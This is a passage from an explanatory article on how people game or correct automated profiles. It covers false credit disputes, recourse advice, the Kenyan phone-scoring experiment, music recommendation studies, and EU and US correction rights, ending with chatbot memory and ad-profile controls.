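|---|---|
| 70%, which means every one that fails | $714 |
| 10% | $5,000 |
| 1% | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | $500,000 |

Most individual false disputes carry almost no penalty. When a bureau rejects one, the entry stays on the file, and the credit repair client has lost only the fee and may try again. Knowingly filing a false identity theft report is a crime, but the regulators brought their credit repair cases against the companies and their owners, not their clients.

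Without a penalty, the bureau can deter the client only by making the dispute less likely to succeed. At a 5% chance of success, the expected gain equals the $100 fee, so the client has no reason to pay. But a person can file a dispute for free, so even a 5% chance is worth $100 to someone willing to lie. This is the worst case, since many people still won't lie or won't make the effort to file.

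People also act on the chances they believe they have. If an advertisement convinces the client that 80% of disputes succeed, the expected profit seems to be $1,500. Regulators can therefore reduce false disputes by stopping companies from exaggerating their results, even if bureaus check no more carefully.

Better checks block false disputes and discourage people from filing them. In the first section's example, 800 of the 1,000 disputes were false, and the bureau fixed 140 entries and spoiled 240. Suppose better checks lower its acceptance rates to 65% for true disputes and 5% for false ones. If everyone still files, the bureau fixes 130 entries and spoils 40, so correction becomes worthwhile. If the false disputes then stop, it still fixes 130, spoils none and has only 200 disputes to investigate.

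Penalizing every failed dispute would be simpler than proving that someone lied, but it would also punish honest people. Suppose a bureau accepts 70% of true disputes and charges $714 for each failure. If correcting an error is worth $2,000 to someone, they still expect to gain about $1,186 by filing without paying a company. If the correction is worth $200, they expect to lose $74, so they leave the error on their file. Honest people also make mistakes, as the FTC's follow-up interviews showed. A fair penalty therefore requires evidence that the person knew the entry was correct.

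Checking also requires evidence to check claims against. If a lender has lost its records, the bureau can't detect a false claim about the loan, so p is zero and no penalty will deter anyone. A prediction that a borrower will default has the same problem, because no document can prove or disprove it. The alternative is to tell the borrower what they would need to change to get a different decision, but this can cause other problems.

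### When recourse lowers accuracy

A lender might tell a rejected applicant that they would qualify if they paid off $500 of debt. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) found that this kind of advice can make the lender's decisions less accurate even if everyone follows it honestly.

The advice usually describes the smallest change that would get someone approved, so it brings people exactly to the line between approval and rejection. If the lender has the most accurate rule possible, people at the line are as likely to default as to repay. The lender was fairly sure that many of the people it rejected would default, but after they move to the line, it can't tell whether they will.

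In the paper's main example, half of the applicants are good risks, and the best rule gets about 12% of its decisions wrong. The table converts the result to 1,000 applicants, assuming that all rejected applicants take the advice and that the lender then approves them.

| | Bad risks approved | Good risks rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recourse | 62 | 62 | 124 |
| Everyone makes a real improvement | 312 | 0 | 312 |
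| Everyone only games the rule | 500 | 0 | 500 |

When the improvement is real, about 250 of the 500 people who follow the advice repay their loans, and the other 250 default. Accuracy falls, but recourse isn't obviously bad, because many of the people who repay would not otherwise have received a loan. If a good loan earns as much as a bad one loses, the lender breaks even on the extra loans. But the people who default may end up worse off than if the lender had rejected them.

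Fokkema and colleagues also tested the idea on real data about credit, income and home loans. In one test on census data, the error rate of a standard linear model rose from 21% to 30%, while that of a decision-tree model fell from 15% to 5%. Errors usually rose on the census and home loan data, but the credit results were inconclusive. They couldn't observe what would happen to people who changed, so they estimated it with another model, and the results depend on how accurate that model was.

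A lender can protect itself by raising its approval threshold before it advises applicants on how to qualify. If applicants only game the rule, the lender approves the same people as before, and the advice has only created extra work for everyone. If they really improve, the lender still approves the same people, but some of them have become safer borrowers. Recourse is therefore much more useful when the lender can check that the change is real.

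The result is no reason to oppose correcting errors. If a file wrongly contains a stranger's default, removing it gives the lender a true picture of the person, who may be far above the approval line rather than at its edge. But a false dispute works like gaming in the model, because it improves the file without changing the person's risk.

### Why keepers may withhold recourse

A keeper may also decide not to give advice. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) studies lenders whose rules are secret. Every piece of advice reveals a set of details that the lender would approve, and people can share it on sites such as forums for loan applicants. Others can then claim the same details without making the change.

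Suppose a lender advises 100 people to pay off $500 of debt. Thirty do so and repay their loans, but another 50 people read about the advice, falsely claim to have paid off the same amount, and default. If a default costs as much as a good loan earns, the lender would have done better to say nothing. But if it can confirm the payments with the card companies, it can reject the false claims, and the advice brings it 30 good customers.

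In simulations with three datasets, Chen and colleagues generally found that as the lender advised a larger share of the people it rejected, fewer improved and more copied. But withholding advice makes it harder to get approved honestly, since people have to follow advice meant for someone else or do without. The added difficulty was often greater for disadvantaged groups. The simulations assume that people reveal the details they know 70% of the time, although the researchers report similar results with other values.

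The researchers suggest that a third party, such as a government, subsidise improvement. Unlike an audit, a subsidy carries no risk of a false accusation. In the simulations, large subsidies narrowed the gaps between groups, but small ones sometimes widened the gaps because only people already close to qualifying could use the subsidy. The researchers leave open how to weigh the expense against the benefits.

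A lender without subsidies might advise only changes it can easily verify. That would help someone who can qualify by paying off a credit card, but not someone whose best route is to earn more from cash jobs that leave few records. The law can also make part of the decision for the keeper, as it does by requiring US credit bureaus to disclose key factors.

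## Experiments with people: who games a profile, and how well

Researchers can test the models of gaming by telling people that a system is judging them and recording how they respond. The most thorough such experiment took place in Kenya, where 27% of adults had a loan from a phone-based lender at the time. These lenders' apps record how applicants use their phones and turn the data into a credit score. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a press report of a fraudster who spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's scoring rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

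### The price of each fake signal

The researchers built a similar app, which 1,557 adults in Nairobi agreed to install. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations stopped the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants cash each week according to what the app recorded.

Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so people who change their phone use to look richer are gaming the profile. But the calls are real, so a lender that checked them would find nothing wrong. The same is true when people pay to be added to strangers' credit cards.

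In the first stage, the researchers paid for one behaviour at a time, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. They also discussed with participants the easiest ways to change each behaviour, which focus groups had suggested. From how participants responded to the payments, they estimated how much effort each change took, assuming that every extra text or call takes a little more effort than the one before. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list these estimates in their online appendix. The last column below shows what they imply for someone who earns one cent per action.

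| Signal | Estimated cost (higher means harder to fake) | Extra actions a week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Calls received are harder to fake than calls made because someone else has to cooperate. Texts received are almost as easy to fake as texts sent, perhaps because a friend will readily reply. The estimate for texts sent is uncertain: the direct measurement was 25 extra texts for each cent of payment, with a standard error of 16. However, a joint test on the incentivised behaviours rejected the hypothesis that people had ignored the payments.

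People changed their behaviour roughly in proportion to the money on offer. They responded less to deductions for a behaviour than to payments for it. Paying for one signal could also distort another. When the researchers paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, possibly to ask friends to ring them.

### What happened when people knew the rule

In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week if the app classed them as, for example, a high earner. Some knew only about this reward, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much each change in their phone use would earn them.

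Under the standard rule for income, people earned more for making calls and less for sending texts. Participants who didn't know this made about five fewer calls than usual and sent about 12 more texts, which lowered their pay. Those who saw the formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. None of these four changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, but across all the challenges, people who knew the formula changed their behavior in the rewarded direction 75% of the time, compared with 38.5% for people who had to guess.

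The researchers compared this standard rule, which they had fitted to ordinary phone use, with one that allowed for gaming. To build the second, they used the measured costs to predict how people would respond to any formula, then chose the one that would be most accurate after people had responded. For income, the two rules paid as follows.

| Payment per action, in US cents | Standard rule | Rule that allows for gaming |
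|---|---|---|
| Call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received between 6pm and 10pm | 0 | −0.121 |

The second rule barely changes the weight on calls, which are harder to fake, but cuts the weight on sent texts by almost three quarters. An evening text counts twice under this rule but still costs the sender only 0.228 cents instead of 0.395.

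Disclosing the formula made the standard rule 23% less accurate. It made the rule that allowed for gaming only 9.3% less accurate, a loss about 59% smaller. The standard errors are 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the sizes of the losses are uncertain, but there is good evidence that the second rule lost less.

At the standard rule's rates, the average changes in calls and texts were worth only about 15 cents a week, which seems too little to explain such a large loss of accuracy. Much of the loss probably came from differences between participants. If every participant sent 17 fewer texts, the app would overpay everyone by the same amount, and the researchers could subtract it. If half the participants sent 34 fewer and the rest changed nothing, the average change would be the same, but the app would mistake a difference in effort for a difference in income.

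### How far the Kenyan results reach

The rules weren't accurate to begin with. Phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in income. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a typical error of $4.00 for the standard rule when it was secret, while the average payment was $3.23. The results on disclosure also come from only about 700 weekly observations, compared with thousands for the cost estimates.

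The experiment probably overstates how willing people are to game a profile, because the researchers invited participants to look like high earners and nobody had to lie or risk prosecution. It may understate how well people game, because participants had only a few weeks to practise and little to gain. The researchers made sure that nobody who had seen a formula later faced the secret version for the same target, although participants could still have told one another. Secrecy protected the standard rule in Nairobi, but the case of the fraudster with 30 SIM cards suggests that it may fail against someone with more time and more to gain.

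Björkegren and colleagues describe two other cases that are closer to a false dispute, because people changed what they reported. In an Indonesian experiment, a question about flat-screen televisions was added to a census, and people then under-reported owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes, and manipulation then reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. The Colombian case was not an experiment, but the stakes were much higher than in Nairobi.

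A bureau or lender could also struggle to copy the method, since it requires paying customers to distort their own data. The researchers therefore tested cheaper ways to measure costs:

- They asked 177 people, including academics, research staff and online workers, to forecast how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The forecasts implied costs that had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured ones, although the forecasters thought faking would be easier than it was.
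- They asked hypothetical survey questions and built rules from the answers. For income, the predicted error after disclosure was $3.88 with the standard rule, $3.64 with the survey-based rule and $3.59 with the rule based on the experiment. For intelligence, the survey-based rule was no better than the standard one.
- They re-estimated the costs as if they had observed each person for only one incentivised week, and on average got almost the same results. A lender that sees each applicant once could therefore use the method, given enough applicants.

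### Knowing the rule and still getting it wrong

The participants in Nairobi had a calculator, but those in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) had only an explanation. The researchers asked 100 Americans to advise a relative on a college application whose outcome an AI system would predict. Each participant had ten hours to divide between improving a résumé and a cover letter, and in some versions also an interview and a LinkedIn profile. A bar chart accurately showed how much weight the system gave each item. The first four hours on an item raised its score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 each, and any further hours by 1 each.

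| Version | Participants | Found the best split |
|---|---|---|
| Two items, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four items, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two items, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four items, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the weights were unequal, people spent too little time on the item that mattered most, by about two hours with two items and four hours with four. In the last version, time spent on the LinkedIn profile was always better spent elsewhere, yet 18 of the 24 participants spent some time on it. When the weights were similar, participants who divided their time badly spent too much on the résumé, which had the lower starting score.

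These mistakes may have lowered scores only slightly. If the résumé's weight was 70% and the cover letter's was 30%, the best split is eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter, which raises the overall score by 24 points. An even split raises it by 22.5 points, about 6% less. A count of wrong answers therefore exaggerates how badly people respond, because a person can miss the best split and still do well. The applications were also imaginary, and people might think harder about their own.

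Ebrahimi and colleagues also showed that a profile's keeper can lose when people game it badly. Suppose 100 good borrowers and 40 bad risks could all reach a lender's cutoff if they understood the rule, but half of each group misjudge it and stop short. The lender avoids 20 bad loans but loses 50 good ones. With 40 good borrowers and 100 bad risks, the same mistakes would help the lender.

The study suggests which kinds of control people can use well, but only indirectly, because participants chose where to put effort and did not edit records. A borrower is in a good position to know whether a payment was late, although the FTC's follow-up interviews showed that honest people sometimes get this wrong. It is harder to judge how much a late payment should count, and most participants in the study misjudged unequal weights even with the right answer in front of them. Letting people correct facts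 about themselves is therefore likely to introduce fewer honest mistakes than letting them adjust how a system weighs those facts.

### Guessing what an AI assessor wants

Many people who face an automated assessment don't know the rule but have ideas about it. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) tested the effect of such ideas in *AI assessment changes human behavior*. They ran twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants (University of St.Gallen, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, 2025). People who expected an AI to assess them tried to appear more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor. According to the Rotterdam School of Management (2025), they did this because they believe AI values analytical qualities most.

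Even if the formula never leaks, a shared guess about it can move many people's answers in the same direction, whether or not the guess is right. Suppose an employer wants intuitive people for a sales job, and 50 intuitive and 50 analytical people apply. If 20 of the intuitive applicants guess wrong and describe themselves as analytical, the employer misses 40% of the people it wants. Those 20 lose too, because they have hidden the quality the employer was looking for.

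The finding complicates laws that require organisations to disclose that they use AI to assess people. Applicants may need to know this to contest a decision, but the notice can change what they say. The studies can't show which version of an applicant is accurate, because people also adjust their answers for human recruiters and may, for example, play down the analytical side they would emphasise to an AI.

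### Listeners who train their recommendations

A job applicant and an employer may want different things from a profile, but a listener and a music service both want it to predict which songs the listener will enjoy. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people still manage what such a system learns about them. They recruited 750 people to use a custom-built music player for two five-minute sessions each, and analysed the results for 657.

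The researchers told half the participants that the player would use their behaviour to recommend music at the end. They told the others only that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and gave a third no information. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone, so differences in the music could not explain differences in behaviour.

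People who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons an average of 11.7 times, compared with 6.4 times for those who thought it tracked listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations used the buttons 3.6 more times than the others, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment during the session to teach the algorithm faster.

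Participants might simply have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue against this because the group told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than the group given no information, although its instructions didn't mention the buttons. Expecting recommendations also increased clicks on other controls that no instructions had mentioned. Their argument is stronger for the difference between the information groups than for the effect of expecting recommendations, because people who expect recommendations may also pay more attention and click more without trying to influence the algorithm.

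In a survey afterwards, 53% said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between sessions, and nearly half described doing something similar on real services. Some ignored content they liked, to avoid getting too much of it. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

A listener who skips a favourite song because they don't want ten more like it is gaming their profile, but this need not make the service worse. The skip misrepresents their taste but helps the service choose what they want to hear. An online music service therefore has much less reason than a lender to resist corrections, since a listener who makes a bad one has to listen to the result. That protection disappears if another company, such as an advertiser or insurer, uses the same profile to learn something else, because the listener's edit may mislead it.

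### Who games best

Technical skill explained little of the difference in gaming ability among people in Nairobi. Those who said they had advanced skills found it about 9% easier to change their phone use, while a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as a person at the 10th. The data did not explain most of that gap. If the researchers offered both people one cent per text and the less able person sent 20 more texts, the other would send 40 more.

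In the music study, people over 35 adapted to the algorithm about as much as younger people did. Older participants clicked more and younger ones skipped more, but both groups responded to the instructions. Motivation seemed to matter more than age. Among people who used music recommendation services more than once a week, the promise of personal recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 among people who used them less often.

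A keeper therefore can't easily tell from someone's age or technical skill whether they are likely to game a profile. It may not always need to, because in some of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations gaming made a rule more accurate. The people who found gaming easiest were also the ones the keeper wanted to identify. For example, if high earners can more easily afford extra calls, a rule that rewards calls will separate them further from everyone else. False disputes could have the opposite effect, since people with accurately recorded defaults have the most to gain from learning how to remove them.

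## Laws and rulings on correcting inferences

People in the Kenyan and music experiments changed a prediction by changing their behaviour. In some places, the law gives people the more direct option of telling the record holder that an entry is wrong. The bank's records can settle a dispute over a missed payment. But when the entry is a model's guess, the person first needs to know what would show that it is wrong.

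### What counts as proof

Some inferences are about present facts, such as whether someone is 17 or works at a hospital, which a passport or payslip can confirm or disprove. To game a correction, a person needs a false document or someone else's, and the organization holding the profile can often check with the issuer.

A forecast, such as whether someone will default or do well in a job, concerns something that has not happened yet. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 20% chance of default. One borrower's repayment does not prove the forecast wrong, because about 800 of them should repay if it is right. If only 80 default, the forecast was almost certainly too high, since chance alone would seldom bring the number below about 175. Only the lender can count the defaults, and only after the loans have ended. Until then, a borrower can contest the data behind the forecast or ask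 how accurate the model has been for similar people.

There is no agreed test for whether a judgement such as "unreliable" or "interested in jazz" is correct. A person can show that the facts behind it are wrong, or that the assessor's opinion was recorded inaccurately. A person's own word is probably the best evidence of their interests, and a music service loses little by accepting it, but it is nearly worthless as evidence of reliability because everyone would claim to be reliable.

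People can contest a record or inference only if they know what the record keeper holds. In *Data Access and AI Explainability*, Pasquale (2025) points out that the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require lenders to disclose the data behind many kinds of algorithmic lending. He imagines a lender that judges a borrower, Alice, by 500 data points, including her grocery purchases and music playlists. The lender deletes a record of 50 visits to the New York Times website in one day, assuming that a browser glitch caused them. If Alice did make the visits, the deletion makes her file less accurate but leaves no wrong entry for her to dispute.

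### Europe: correcting the record but not the opinion

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement. Whoever holds the data normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. The regulation does not explain when an inference is inaccurate, so the EU's Court of Justice has had to decide this case by case.

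In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam asked to see his script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, so an opinion about a person can be personal data. But he could not use the right to correction to improve his answers. The script is meant to show what a candidate knew on the day, so wrong answers are accurate data for that purpose. He could have asked for a correction if the institute had mixed up two scripts, lost some of his pages or misrecorded the examiner's comments.

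Like American borrowers, Europeans could probably correct the data behind a credit score but not the score itself.

*Deldits* (2025) concerned a present fact. Hungary had granted asylum to an Iranian transgender man, who had supplied medical certificates, but registered him as female. It later refused to change the entry because he had not proved he had undergone surgery. The court held that an authority may ask for the relevant and sufficient evidence it can reasonably require to show that an entry is wrong, but that Hungary could not demand proof of surgery. The ruling limits the burden a keeper can put on honest people, whereas the theory of strategic classification lets the keeper choose that burden. Comcast's demand for a notarised affidavit would be a harder case, because an affidavit is far less burdensome than surgery.

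The GDPR also lets people who contest an entry ask the keeper to stop using it while checking its accuracy, with exceptions such as legal claims. American borrowers don't have this right in an ordinary dispute. The right protects a person whose mortgage application can't wait, but it also lets someone contest an accurate record of a default just before applying for a loan and keep it out of use for a few weeks, even if the dispute fails. Faster checks reduce both the honest person's wait and the cheat's advantage.

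### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR also provides a second way to challenge forecasts, through its limits on decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency. The court rejected credit agencies' argument that the rules on automated decisions did not apply to them because they only supply a number and the lender decides.

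In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court decided what information a person must receive to contest such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her the formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

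An explanation of this kind resembles the advice that lenders give rejected applicants about how to qualify. A customer who learns that three changes of address lowered her score can point out that one was a clerical error, but someone else can learn from the same explanation to leave an address out. The right to contest the decision is harder to game than the explanation, because a human reviewer can ask for evidence and reject the person's account. It also guarantees less, since the reviewer may look at everything and keep the forecast.

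EU governments are revising these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, the governments' draft keeps the general prohibition on solely automated decisions but lets a company treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. More lenders could therefore rely on the contract exception.

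The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not always be personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. People would have no right to correct a profile that fell outside the definition. The governments rejected the change, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### Abusive requests in Europe

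Under the GDPR, a data controller may refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", or charge a reasonable fee for it, but must prove that the request meets that description. The leading case concerns a request for access to data, which usually comes before a request for correction.

A man in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run German optician, and thirteen days later asked what data it held on him. The optician refused, citing reports that he regularly signed up for newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal, according to the court's press release, *A request for access to one's own personal data* (2026).

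In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (19 March 2026), the CJEU held that a data controller can treat even a first access request as excessive if it shows that the person wanted to artificially create the conditions for a claim, not to check how their data was used. A public record of the person making many similar requests followed by compensation claims can help prove this, as can the fact that they volunteered the data and how soon the request followed. Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union Rules* (2026) describes the standard of proof as high and advises companies against using the judgment to refuse requests that are merely challenging.

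The test concerns what the person wants, so it is poorly suited to identifying false disputes. Someone who asks a lender to delete a true default wants a cheaper loan, and so does someone who asks it to delete a false one. The number of requests is also an unclear sign of abuse, since a victim of identity theft may have to write to twenty lenders. A keeper has little need of the abuse clause, which only saves it the trouble of checking, because it can already refuse a correction if the entry is accurate.

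The Commission proposed a looser test. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, a keeper could refuse an access request from someone abusing their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", and would have to establish the abuse only to a reasonable level. Read broadly, that wording could cover a worker seeking evidence for a pay claim, or the unions and journalists who, according to Pasquale, use access requests to expose troubling practices. The EU's data protection authorities welcomed a clarification but wanted it tied to abusive intention, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

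The governments moved towards the authorities' position in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft that dropped the lower standard of proof and required the keeper to demonstrate an abusive intention. Its examples include someone who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, and someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm, but it adds that repeated requests are not automatically excessive. The draft refers to requests under any of the regulation's rights, so its reasoning would also cover corrections. It applies a similar test to complaints to regulators.

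The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament should settle its position in February, after which the two sides can negotiate. Until they agree on a text, the existing clause and the *Brillen Rottler* ruling apply.

### California and Colorado

California's Consumer Privacy Act has included a right to correct since January 2023. Its definition of personal information expressly covers inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour, abilities or psychological trends. In March 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people may see such inferences even if the business generated them itself or drew them from public records. The business does not have to reveal how it made them.

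The state's regulations require a business to weigh all the circumstances, including whether the information is objective or subjective. The business may refuse a correction if the entry is more likely than not accurate. If it did not collect the information itself and has no documents to support it, the person's statement that the entry is wrong may be enough to show that it is. This provision resembles the American rule that a credit bureau must delete what it can't verify, but it leaves the business some discretion.

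The standard works for an estimated age but not for a 20% chance of default, which is neither accurate nor inaccurate about one person. California deals with some forecasts separately, through rules on automated decisions about loans, housing, jobs and similar matters. From January 2027, people will be able to opt out of such decisions, with several exceptions, including one for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

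Two clauses in the California rules address gaming. A business may refuse a request if it has a good-faith, reasonable and documented belief that the request is fraudulent or abusive. It may also refuse a request that repeats one it rejected within the past six months, unless the person supplies new documents. The second clause is more precise than the federal frivolous-dispute rule, under which TransUnion said it might dismiss repeated disputes. People know that new documents will reopen their case, and a business needs to respond only twice a year to a company that sends the same letter every month.

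Colorado's Privacy Act, in force since July 2023, gives a similar right to correct, and a business there may also refuse if the entry is more likely than not accurate. The act has no direct equivalent of California's clause on fraudulent requests, but a business can decline a request if it can't confirm who sent it. Anyone whose request fails can appeal within the company, which must answer in writing and explain how to contact the attorney general.

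Neither state's act covers credit reports to the extent that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates them, so these rights matter mainly for other profiles, such as those that data brokers and advertisers keep.

### How the refusal rules compare

| | US credit disputes | EU | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The bureau, if it reasonably determines that the dispute is frivolous | The keeper, which must prove that the request is unfounded or excessive | The business, which must document its belief that the request is fraudulent or abusive | The business, if it can't confirm who sent the request |
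| What the person learns | The reasons and what information is missing, within five business days | The reasons and how to complain or sue, within a month | The refusal and the reasons for it | The reasons and how to appeal, within 45 days |
| Penalty for a wrong refusal | Damages, including $100 to $1,000 without proof of loss if the violation was wilful | Compensation for proven damage, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Fines of up to about $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional | Civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation |

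In all four systems the keeper decides first, although it has an interest in the answer. The systems differ in what the keeper must be able to show later. An American bureau can quickly call a dispute frivolous because the letter contains too little information. A European keeper has to prove something about the person's request or motives, which may take more work than checking the entry. Most European keepers will probably find it easier to investigate, which is better for accuracy as long as they have something to check the claim against.

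The American notice is the most useful to an honest person, since it identifies the missing evidence and arrives within days. A credit repair company can also use it to improve its next letter. This does little harm if the missing item is a document that is hard to forge, but if it is only a more specific reason, software can write one for free.

Whether the penalties change a profile keeper's behaviour depends on how often they are imposed. People in California can't sue over a refused correction, so they must rely on the state to act. Suppose the state fines a business for one in every 1,000 wrong refusals. At the basic rate, the expected cost of each wrong refusal is at most about $2.70. That is less than the cost of a few minutes of an employee's time, so it would be cheaper for the business to refuse requests without reviewing them.

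American borrowers can sue, and for wilful violations they can receive a minimum award without proving a loss. In Europe, the Court of Justice held in *Brillen Rottler* that people can claim compensation for distress over losing control of their data only if they show that they suffered it and their own conduct was not the determining cause. People therefore cannot profit from provoking a refusal. Honest people with small losses also have little reason to go to court, so European keepers have more to fear from a regulator's fine than from lawsuits.

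### A right to reasonable inferences

None of these laws lets a person challenge a forecast because the model behind it is bad. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argued that European law should allow such challenges. They noted that data protection law mostly governs the inputs to an analysis, although it is the results that harm people. In *YS and Others* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in a residence permit file was not personal data, and that data protection law was not meant to let applicants check it.

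Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to justify three things:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision;
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

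Under the proposal, a person could afterwards challenge an unreasonable inference. For example, a lender might mark people down for using their phones at night. A night-shift nurse could not show that the data are wrong, because she does use her phone then. But she could ask for evidence that night-time use predicts default, and object if the lender had none.

A cheat gains much less from this kind of challenge than from an ordinary dispute. The nurse makes no claim about herself, so she has nothing to fake, and if she wins, the lender has to stop using the signal for everyone. As with any disclosed rule, though, the lender's justification could lead some high-risk borrowers to put their phones away in the evening.

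Matsumi and Solove, in *The Prediction Society* (2025), raise a problem for any right of correction. People can't disprove a forecast before the event, and acting on the forecast can prevent the evidence against it from appearing. If a lender refuses everyone its model marks as likely to default, it never learns how many would have repaid. The statistical test in Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would then rely on other people's loans. A lender could solve this by approving a small random sample of those it would normally refuse, but it would bear the losses.

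*Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data* (Kesari and Verstraete, 2025) criticises American regulators for asking that unusual credit data have a "nexus", or connection, with creditworthiness. Machine learning often finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, and a plausible story is easy to invent afterwards. If drinking coffee at breakfast turned out to predict repayment, a lender could explain that coffee drinkers are more alert. A company asked to show that its inferences are relevant could do the same, so the requirement might exclude useful signals that nobody can explain and admit useless ones that have a good explanation.

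Their criticism weakens the second of the three justifications more than the third, because they also want regulators to test whether a variable predicts the outcome. Their criticism is also compatible with excluding accurate data because using it is unfair. The CFPB's 2025 ban on medical debt in credit scoring, which a federal court later struck down, arguably rested on the view that nobody should lose credit because they fell ill.

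Kesari and Verstraete also object to using gaming as a general excuse for secrecy. They argue that secrecy should depend on whether people actually manipulate a signal and whether this harms anyone, for example by giving people loans they can't repay. They suggest that regulators audit models for manipulation as well as for accuracy and fairness. A lender that refused to explain its use of night-time phone data would then have to show that borrowers could fake the signal and that faking it would do harm. The Kenyan experiment shows that a lender could test both claims.

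## AI profiles in use: where people can already correct them

People can already correct several AI profiles in everyday use. How much they fake depends largely on what a false correction would earn them. The gain varies by profile, from almost nothing to a job interview or a cheaper loan.

### Chatbot memories and interest profiles

OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024. The chatbot saves short notes, such as that a user is vegetarian or has a young daughter, and uses them in later conversations. OpenAI let users read the saved notes, delete any of them, tell the chatbot to remember or forget something, or switch the feature off. OpenAI didn't ask users to prove that their notes were true, because someone who enters a false note mostly gets worse answers.

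In April 2025 OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, which made correction harder. After a user deletes the note "vegetarian", ChatGPT may still suggest meatless recipes because it can infer the preference from old chats about cooking. To prevent this, the user has to delete those chats or turn the feature off. Similarly, borrowers can change a credit score only through the data behind it.

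A user could gain more from a false memory if the chatbot relied on it to decide what to allow. For example, someone might claim to be a nurse to get franker answers about drug doses. If stored claims gave users access to such answers, the company would have a reason to check them.

People can also correct their advertising profiles without giving proof. Google's My Ad Center, which opened in October 2022, let people ask for more or fewer ads on a topic and change some of the categories Google had guessed, such as their level of education. Suppose an advertiser pays $5 for every thousand ads it shows to people with a degree. Someone who falsely claims a degree and sees a thousand of those ads wastes at most $5 of the advertiser's money.

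Gaming does so little harm here that it can't justify weak controls, but some controls have been weak anyway. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls with more than 20,000 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Depending on the volunteer's group, the button sent YouTube a different signal or none. Compared with sending nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of similar unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, a dislike prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. The volunteers may have been unusually critical of YouTube, and the company may have changed its system since. But the result helps explain why people in the music experiment skipped songs they liked or kept separate accounts, since people change their behavior to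 control their profile when the official controls do little.

### Age estimation: who gets the errors

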